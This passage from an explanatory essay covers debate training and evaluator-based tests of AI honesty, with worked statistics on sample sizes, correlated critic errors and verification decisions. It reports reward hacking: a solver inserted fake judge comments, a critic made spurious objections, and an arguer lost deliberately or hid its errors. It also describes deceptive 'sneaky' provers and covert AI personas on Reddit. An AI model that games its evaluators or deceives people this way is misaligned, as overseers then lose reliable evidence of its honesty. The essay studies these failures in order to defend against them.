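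Suppose w is 1 and the model starts with scores of 0.8 for the true answer and 0.6 for the false one. Finding better arguments for the true answer can raise its reward by at most 0.2, while arguing badly for the false answer can raise it by up to 0.6.

| | T | F | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The model argues the false side worse | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Another skilled arguer takes over the false side | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

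In the second row, the reward has more than doubled, but the case for the truth is no better and the evaluators are no harder to fool. The last row shows what would happen if the evaluators met an arguer who was trying to win. Changing the weight w does not help, because deliberately losing when arguing the false side raises the reward whenever w is above zero.

The evaluators' accuracy would also appear to improve, from 60% to 75% if the scores are acceptance rates, because the evaluators could now recognise a false answer by the weak argument for it. This might help users as long as the model keeps making weak arguments for false answers, but it would not protect them from a deceptive model.

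The developer can remove the incentive to lose by giving the false side to a separate arguer and rewarding that arguer with F. This second arguer should be at least as skilled as the first. The same model can play both parts if training rewards each argument for the success of its own side.

A problem remains if different evaluators hear the two arguers. Both arguers may learn to flatter, which might raise T to 0.9 and F to 0.8. Each arguer would gain, although the gap would shrink to 0.1. Neither would have any reason to expose the other's tricks, because no evaluator hears them both.

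In a debate, one evaluator hears both sides and divides a probability of 1 between them, so one side can gain only if the other loses. If both flatter her equally, neither benefits, but either can gain by pointing out an error in the other's case. Each side's reward is the probability the evaluator gives it, so the developer can calculate the reward without knowing which answer is true. The developer still needs known answers to check whether the evaluator's verdicts are right.

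### What training on debates has achieved

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model by having it debate itself about short stories. The evaluator, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read the stories. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, even though nobody had rewarded them for accuracy. Training the same model for consultancy raised its success rate from 36% to 50% but did not make the evaluator more accurate.

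Training also led the debater to quote 96% more words from the story, while the consultant learned to quote less and repeat itself. But rebuttal seems to have contributed little to the evaluator's accuracy. The evaluator was right 77% of the time when it read debates, and 75% of the time when it read two consultants' cases side by side, neither written in reply to the other.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a more capable model on a harder task. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, choosing its own answers. The same model, with different instructions, acted as a critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.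 For comparison, the researchers trained one solver without a critic and another by checking its answers against the correct ones.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Evaluator's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Evaluator's votes after debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The difference between the first two rows is small and comes from only seven training runs. The results after accuracy peaked matter more. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability is very useful because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

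The solver trained alone had learned a crude trick of inserting comments that seemed to come from the evaluator or a critic. When the evaluator was a weakened version of the model, for example, the solver wrote that the judge was convinced. With the standard evaluator, such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The solver trained in debates did not learn to do this.

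An opponent seems to have been essential. Showing the evaluator two rival solutions and asking it to choose the better one led to faster reward hacking than showing it one. Side-by-side consultancies gave good results, but Arnesen and colleagues used them only to test a finished model. Side-by-side comparison may help an evaluator judge arguments from a model that wasn't trained to win such comparisons.

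The critic also learned to exploit its reward. Some versions had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but the critic was rewarded for every rejection, so it stopped conceding and quibbled over the wording of problems. In early experiments, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every time, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit them to between 50 and 150 words. They think that without some such restriction, debate training probably leads to hacking the evaluator by default.

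In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why training can work even if the critic is dishonest. The developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the critic after training, so the critic may lie as long as the solver learns to answer correctly. But they worry that a word limit stops the critic from explaining subtle errors. A reader who wanted to use the whole debate, and not just the solver's answer, would also have to worry about being misled by the critic.

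Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with another team's similar experiment on easier problems. The solver also became more accurate in that experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the evaluator's verdicts got worse. A rise in the solver's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the evaluator has become more reliable. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's starting model could already solve most of its problems, while their own still had room to improve.

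Competition has not always helped. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) found that an adversarial reward gave no net gain over a non-competitive one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives in prover–estimator debate, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### How training can spoil each test

The both-sides test works only on questions that people can already settle. A model trained on such questions may learn that honesty is rewarded when people can check its claims. Its score would then be weak evidence of how honest it is on the questions people most need help with.

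Learning to convince an evaluator of the truth can be hard even when the answers are known. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned reasonably well. They rewarded another for bringing the evaluator to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The evaluator may have changed its verdict too rarely, or voted too erratically, for the critic to learn which arguments worked. An arguer may therefore get a low score even when it knows the answer.

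An evaluator's weaknesses are easier to learn than how to solve the problems. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the solver that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The solver that learned from the evaluator's votes lost less of its reward on new problems, probably because each problem needs its own mathematics, while the same trick works on the evaluator every time. Similarly, the models that Wei and colleagues trained as prosecutors invented more facts when they later played house sellers and nutritionists.

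Using several evaluators removes the reward for exploiting one evaluator's quirks, but not the reward for exploiting biases they all share, because a majority vote can't correct those.

In a rebuttal test, the arguer is rewarded when its argument survives a critic, so it can increase its reward by making fewer errors or by hiding them better. In the earlier example, a single critic caught 60% of flawed arguments, 65% of all arguments survived, and 69% of the survivors were sound. If training teaches the arguer to hide its errors so that the critic catches only 20% of flawed arguments, 85% of all arguments survive, but only 53% of the survivors are sound. The arguer's score rises by 20 points, even though survival is now almost no evidence that an argument is sound.

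Developers can counteract this by training the critic as well, provided they penalize it for false objections. If they reward the critic for every argument it defeats, it will learn to attack sound arguments too. A developer who has the correct answers can reward it only for defeating arguments with false conclusions. This is still imperfect, because some bad arguments have true conclusions.

A durability test is usually too slow for training. Wei and colleagues updated their models 100 times. If each update had required a two-month follow-up, training would have taken almost 17 years. The developer could train another model to predict from the conversation whether a belief will last, but the arguer could then learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

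Rewarding durability could also encourage tactics that make a false belief last. An arguer might warn people that anyone who disagrees has been bribed, or get them to announce their new belief to friends so that they would be embarrassed to give it up. It could also steer them towards claims they are unlikely to hear about again.

### Keeping some tests out of training

The obvious precaution is to train on some tests and keep others to check the result. Kenton and colleagues could tell that their solver was hacking the evaluator only because they had correct answers that weren't used in the solver's reward. For tasks without such answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest checking against a more powerful evaluator that is kept out of training.

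Testing an arguer on an evaluator it wasn't trained against can reveal whether it has learned tricks that work only on the training evaluator. Arnesen and colleagues compared how often their models won with the evaluator used in training and with GPT-4o, which wasn't. The correlation between the two win rates was 0.98 across successive versions of the debater but only 0.51 for the consultant, which suggests that part of what the consultant had learned was specific to its training evaluator.

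A high correlation does not show that the arguments are honest, though. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to persuade one Llama model also became better at persuading a Mistral model and a Qwen model. The arguments may have been more informative, or all three evaluators may have shared a weakness. The models that Wen and colleagues trained misled people who had never given them rewards. So the tester should run a both-sides test with the new evaluator, not just check that the arguer still persuades it.

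The tester can combine unfamiliar questions, different evaluators and a critic that the arguer has not encountered. If the gap disappears, the tester can change these one at a time to find which was responsible. The durability test is also more useful for checking a finished model than for training one, because there is time to wait two months for the result.

A test stops being independent once the developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true persuasion gap of 0.20, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05. The highest measured gap will be about 0.29 on average, although that version is no better than the rest. The developer should measure the chosen version again with new questions and evaluators. If she keeps changing the training until the model passes, she is effectively training on the test, even if the reward doesn't include the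 test scores.

### Refreshing and hardening the evaluators

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of rewards, however intelligent, will learn to exploit that source's flaws unless something else prevents this. One response is to replace the evaluators regularly. New evaluators won't have learned to recognise an arguer's habitual signals, and an exploit that worked only on the previous group will stop earning rewards. But replacement doesn't remove biases that the old and new evaluators share. It also makes scores harder to compare over time, since a change may come from the evaluators rather than the arguments. Having a few of the old evaluators judge the new arguments as well would help to show which is responsible.

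The developer can also train evaluators to resist deception. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with a model that solved school mathematics problems in two roles. It earned the highest rewards for convincing a much smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones, and repeated the process.

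The model in the sneaky role generally needed more training each round to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with newly trained deceivers. Larger verifiers resisted these attacks better, while some of the smaller ones remained vulnerable until the fourth round.

Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions as the rounds went on. They became less accurate at spotting errors in the sneaky ones, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The decline is not surprising, because the contractors, unlike the verifier, had not trained on earlier sneaky solutions.

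Even with separate roles, the arguer can still reveal which role it is playing. Kirchner and colleagues tried a second reward that gave the model a fixed penalty whenever its solution did not fit its role. Training went worse, and they suspect that the two roles had developed different styles. A verifier can then tell them apart without checking any mathematics, and will be fooled by a deceiver who copies the helpful style. A tester can check for this by having another model rewrite all the solutions in one style before the verifier sees them.

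The model in the helpful role wrote more clearly but solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, whose solutions had become almost unreadable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this loss of accuracy by letting one model solve the problem and training another to explain its answer. The deceptive explainer receives the correct answer, so it knows what to avoid without having to solve the problem. Both methods need questions with known answers, so it is uncertain whether the evaluators' resistance would extend to other questions.

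A similar procedure could train human evaluators. A developer would train an arguer to persuade people of falsehoods, collect the arguments that worked, and have people and other models identify the techniques they used. The evaluators would practise recognising those techniques, perhaps with help from a model trained to flag them, and then judge arguments from a newly trained deceiver. Suppose a certain kind of misleading comparison appears in 30% of arguments for false answers and 10% of arguments for true ones. An evaluator who thought a claim was 50% likely to be true should lower that to 25% after spotting the comparison. But the next deceiver will probably learn to avoid it, so the developer has to keep measuring how informative each warning sign is.

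This work would produce a model that is very good at deceiving people and a list of methods that a fraudster could use. The developer would have to guard both, and might decide that the most effective techniques are too dangerous to teach widely.

Training of this kind may also make evaluators more suspicious of true and false answers alike. Suppose it lowers their acceptance of false answers from 60% to 30%, but also lowers their acceptance of true ones from 80% to 50%. The gap between the two is still 20 points, the same as before training. The developer should therefore give evaluators good arguments for surprising truths as well as deceptive arguments, and reward them as much for accepting the good arguments as for rejecting the deceptive ones.

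## Combining the tests: order, cost and error rates

In an invented case, Nadia runs a patients' charity and has no training in statistics. An official report says that 180 of the 300 clinics in her region met a waiting-time target. An AI system tells her that only 100 did, because the report used last year's figures for 80 clinics that have since fallen behind. If the AI is right, most clinics are missing the target, and she should launch a campaign before the health authority sets its budget in three weeks. If it is wrong, a campaign would waste money and embarrass the charity.

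### Testing the claim and testing the method

Nadia can test this argument by having a critic attack it, showing it to people with different views of the health service, or asking a fresh copy of the AI to defend the report. But she can't calculate a persuasion gap, just like the doctor asking about two untested drugs, and she can't learn from one argument how often the critic misses errors.

For that she needs similar questions with known answers, such as statistics that an agency later corrected and others that auditors confirmed. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) describes one such collection, SPOT, made from scientific papers with errors that their authors acknowledged or that led to a retraction. SPOT has two weaknesses that Nadia's collection would share. A paper may contain errors that nobody has recorded, and a model may point to the right theorem but give an irrelevant reason.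 An expert should therefore read the objections, not just count them.

The AI's record also gives her a starting probability. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts confirmed 83.2% of 316 mistakes that an AI checker had reported in published AI papers. But in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models were given full articles from eight journals and reported "clear errors" in most of them. Gemma 3 27B did so for almost every article, so its reports are very weak evidence of an error.

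Suppose 30% of the AI's past objections to official statistics were right. Nadia should take this figure from objections that the AI raised unprompted. A test set in which half the objections are right by design can show how good a critic is, but not how often the AI is right.

### Sample sizes and prices

Suppose the AI persuades 60% of evaluators when it defends true figures and 50% when it defends false ones. A tester usually wants an 80% chance of detecting such a difference (80% power), and at most a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. Select Statistics' *Comparing Two Proportions* gives the number of evaluators needed on each side:

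n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The formula gives 385 per side. A table from a Cambridge research unit, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, gives 389. Detecting 55% against 50% takes about 1,560 per side, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number required.

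These evaluators should not all hear about the same statistic. If the gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a test with ten questions has a standard error of about 8 points, no matter how many people take part. With 100 questions, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

A durability test is much more expensive. If a 10-point gap shrinks to 4 points by the follow-up, the tester needs about 2,450 people per side to detect the smaller gap. If only 58% return, as in one of the experiments described earlier, the tester has to recruit about 4,200 per side.

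Costello and colleagues report median conversation lengths of 5 to 10 minutes in the conspiracy experiments. Suppose each evaluator costs £4 including fees, and a statistician who can see the clinics' returns costs £1,000.

| Check | People | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI critic attacks the argument | 0 | under £5 | minutes |
| Statistician checks the returns | 1 | £1,000 | days |
| Both-sides test for a 10-point gap | 770 | £3,080 | a week or more |
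| Both-sides test for a 5-point gap | 3,120 | £12,480 | a week or more |
| Durability test for a 4-point gap | 8,400 | over £33,000 | two months |

The durability test would finish long after the budget vote. A both-sides test costs more than the statistician, so it makes sense only if many decisions will depend on the same AI. The smaller both-sides test costs about £31 per claim when spread over 100 claims.

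The AI critic should usually come first because it is so cheap. According to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 known errors in 26 mathematics and computer science papers. All of those papers were flawed, so the result doesn't show how often the model would object to a sound one. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes early checks that catch obvious errors and deeper, more expensive ones that require someone to redo the calculation, consult outside sources or bring in an expert.

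### How many judgements a debate needs

A debate can reduce expert time by narrowing a dispute to something small. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict, if the honest debater argues as well as possible. The judge may read bits from the debate or from the data it concerns.

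Suppose an AI's calculation has a million elementary steps. The AI writes down the result of every step, and its opponent names a step it considers wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step this is, since 2²⁰ is about a million. She reads three more to see the step's two inputs and its result, then checks whether the result follows. In general, a calculation with s steps requires her to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any question an efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge reads need only grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

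The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. It is still unknown whether debates between real language models need so few checks.

Nadia's dispute also involves evidence about individual clinics, which is less clear-cut than arithmetic. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers claims that depend on a majority. The AI says that 200 of the 300 clinics missed the target. If most clinics did not miss it, at least 50 of those 200 must have met it. Checking one of the 200 at random then has at least a one in four chance of exposing the error, and 11 such checks would all fail to expose it at most about 4% of the time.

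Nadia can do better, because the report and the AI give the same answer for 120 of these clinics. If she accepts those shared answers, the 50 mistakes must be among the other 80 clinics, and four random checks among those 80 would have less than a 2% chance of finding no mistakes.

If the AI had claimed that 151 clinics missed the target, one mistake would overturn its conclusion, so someone would have to check all 151. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, an opponent can win by showing that an argument is this fragile. The number of checks also grows quickly with the depth of the argument. If the evidence about each clinic depended on another majority of the same kind, each check would have only a one in 16 chance of finding an error, and it would take 47 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only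 query human judgements and has no information about how people make them.

### When two tests make the same mistake

Suppose that each of two critics passes 90% of good arguments and 30% of bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of bad arguments will get past both. If their mistakes always have the same cause, 30% will get past both, so the second critic adds nothing.

Doctors have the same problem when two medical tests depend on the same biological mechanism. Hudak, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests*, handle it by adding a covariance. If the critics pass shares b₁ and b₂ of bad arguments, then

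P(both pass a bad argument) = b₁b₂ + c.

The covariance c is zero if the mistakes are independent. Its maximum is the smaller of b₁ and b₂, minus their product, which is 0.21 here. It can also be negative, so critics who specialise in different errors may together pass fewer than 9% of bad arguments.

To estimate c, the tester gives both critics the same arguments with known flaws and counts the results. With 200 bad arguments, they might be:

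| | Second critic passes it | Second critic rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| First critic passes it | 36 | 24 |
| First critic rejects it | 24 | 116 |

Each critic passes 60 of the 200 bad arguments, or 30%, and both pass 36, or 18%. If their errors were independent, both would pass 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, so the estimate of c is 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09. The 95% confidence interval for the 18% runs from about 13% to 23%. With only 50 bad arguments, it would run from about 7% to 29%, which is too wide to rule out independence.

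The tester should make the same table for good arguments. Suppose 82% of those pass both critics. If the AI's argument about the clinics also passes both, Nadia's probability rises from 30% to 66%. She would have put it at 79% if she had assumed the critics' mistakes were independent, and it should be 56% if the critics shared all their mistakes.

AI critics often share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct connection between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all gave wrong answers to 6 of 46 difficult science questions.

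*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses another measure of overlap. It takes the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. In the table above, at least one critic wrongly passes 84 arguments and both pass 36 of them, so the share is 43%. Independent critics with the same error rates would score 18%.

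Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. They suggest that researchers should often prefer a less reliable safeguard if it fails for different reasons than the others. Nadia could replace her second critic with a retired clinic manager who passes 40% of bad arguments. If his mistakes are unrelated to the first critic's, both will pass only 12% of bad arguments, compared with 18% for the original pair.

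### Exposing people to false arguments

A both-sides test with human evaluators requires the tester to mislead some of them. Under the American Psychological Association's rules, reproduced in Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as they can, at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data.

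People can consent without learning which side they will hear. Costello and colleagues told participants in advance that information in the study might be inaccurate. Researchers from the University of Zurich instead secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where people invite challenges to their opinions. The researchers' accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It later said that the team would not publish the results and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

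Debriefing people who were shown false claims does not always undo the harm. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, found that false claims about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Among people who also read a standard debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than in a group that never saw the claims. Another version gave people a detailed fact-check immediately after their beliefs were measured and required them to click a button affirming that they had seen false information. It improved accuracy by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect on accuracy.

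The benefits of debriefing can last at least a week. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people who had read fake news stories about COVID-19 and then received a detailed debriefing. Their false beliefs had declined, and the stories' small effects on planned health behaviour had disappeared.

A durability test creates a harder problem, because measuring whether a false belief lasts two months means leaving people misled for two months. The tester should use falsehoods that nobody will act on, such as the myth that toilets flush in opposite directions in each hemisphere. Clayton and colleagues found that even standard debriefings usually worked for myths like this. The tester should also send the correction to everyone who drops out, since they heard the false argument too.

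### When to act, abstain or verify

Suppose that a campaign based on a false claim would cost the charity £40,000, and that ignoring a true claim would cost it £10,000 in lost benefits. If p is the probability that the AI is right, Nadia's expected losses are:

- accept the claim and campaign: (1 − p) × £40,000
- abstain: p × £10,000
- pay the statistician, assuming he is always right: £1,000

She should choose the smallest. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy of this kind has two thresholds if the probabilities are accurate. Nadia should abstain if p is below 10%, accept if it is above 97.5%, and pay the statistician in between. If he charged more than £8,000, she should never hire him and should campaign only if p is above 80%.

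She starts with p at 30%, so without any other test she should hire the statistician. Suppose she uses an AI critic first. If it rejects the argument, p falls to 6% and she can abstain. If it passes the argument, p rises to 56% and she still needs the statistician. Using the critic first lowers her expected loss from £1,000 to £780 plus the critic's fee.

Adding one more critic after the first has passed the argument would be pointless. Even if its mistakes were independent, p would become 79% or 16%, and Nadia would hire the statistician either way. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check that cannot change the decision has no value, however much uncertainty it removes. It also notes that two checks can be useful together when neither is useful alone. If two more independent critics both rejected the argument, p would fall to 3%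 and Nadia could abstain. The option of consulting both is worth about £160 to her.

The statistician may also make mistakes. If he is right 90% of the time and Nadia consults him while p is 30%, his confirmation will raise it only to 79%, just below the 80% she needs to campaign. Hiring him would therefore be a waste of money, and she should abstain. If an independent critic has already passed the argument, his confirmation will raise p to 92%, and hiring him is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues show that with any imperfect check, even a favourable result cannot justify acting if the possible harm is great enough.

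Someone who makes many such decisions can save a lot of expert time. When Kiyani and colleagues applied a two-threshold rule to a model solving Sudoku puzzles, it solved 43.1% of them with 2.87 thorough checks per puzzle, compared with 44.2% and 5.32 checks when every step was checked. On the hardest mathematics problems they tried, where the quick check was less decisive, using fewer thorough checks reduced accuracy more. Their method also randomly selects a few confident cases for thorough checking, because otherwise nobody would notice if the quick check stopped working.

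Direct verification is cheaper than any test with human evaluators when the disputed fact is already public or one phone call would settle it. If the clinics publish their waiting times, looking up four of the disputed ones might cost Nadia £50 of her time. The AI critic would still cost less. But with verification at £50, the thresholds move to 0.5% and 99.9%. The critic's verdict would leave p at 6% or 56%, both between the thresholds, so she would look the clinics up either way. She should therefore do that before asking any human or AI to assess the argument.
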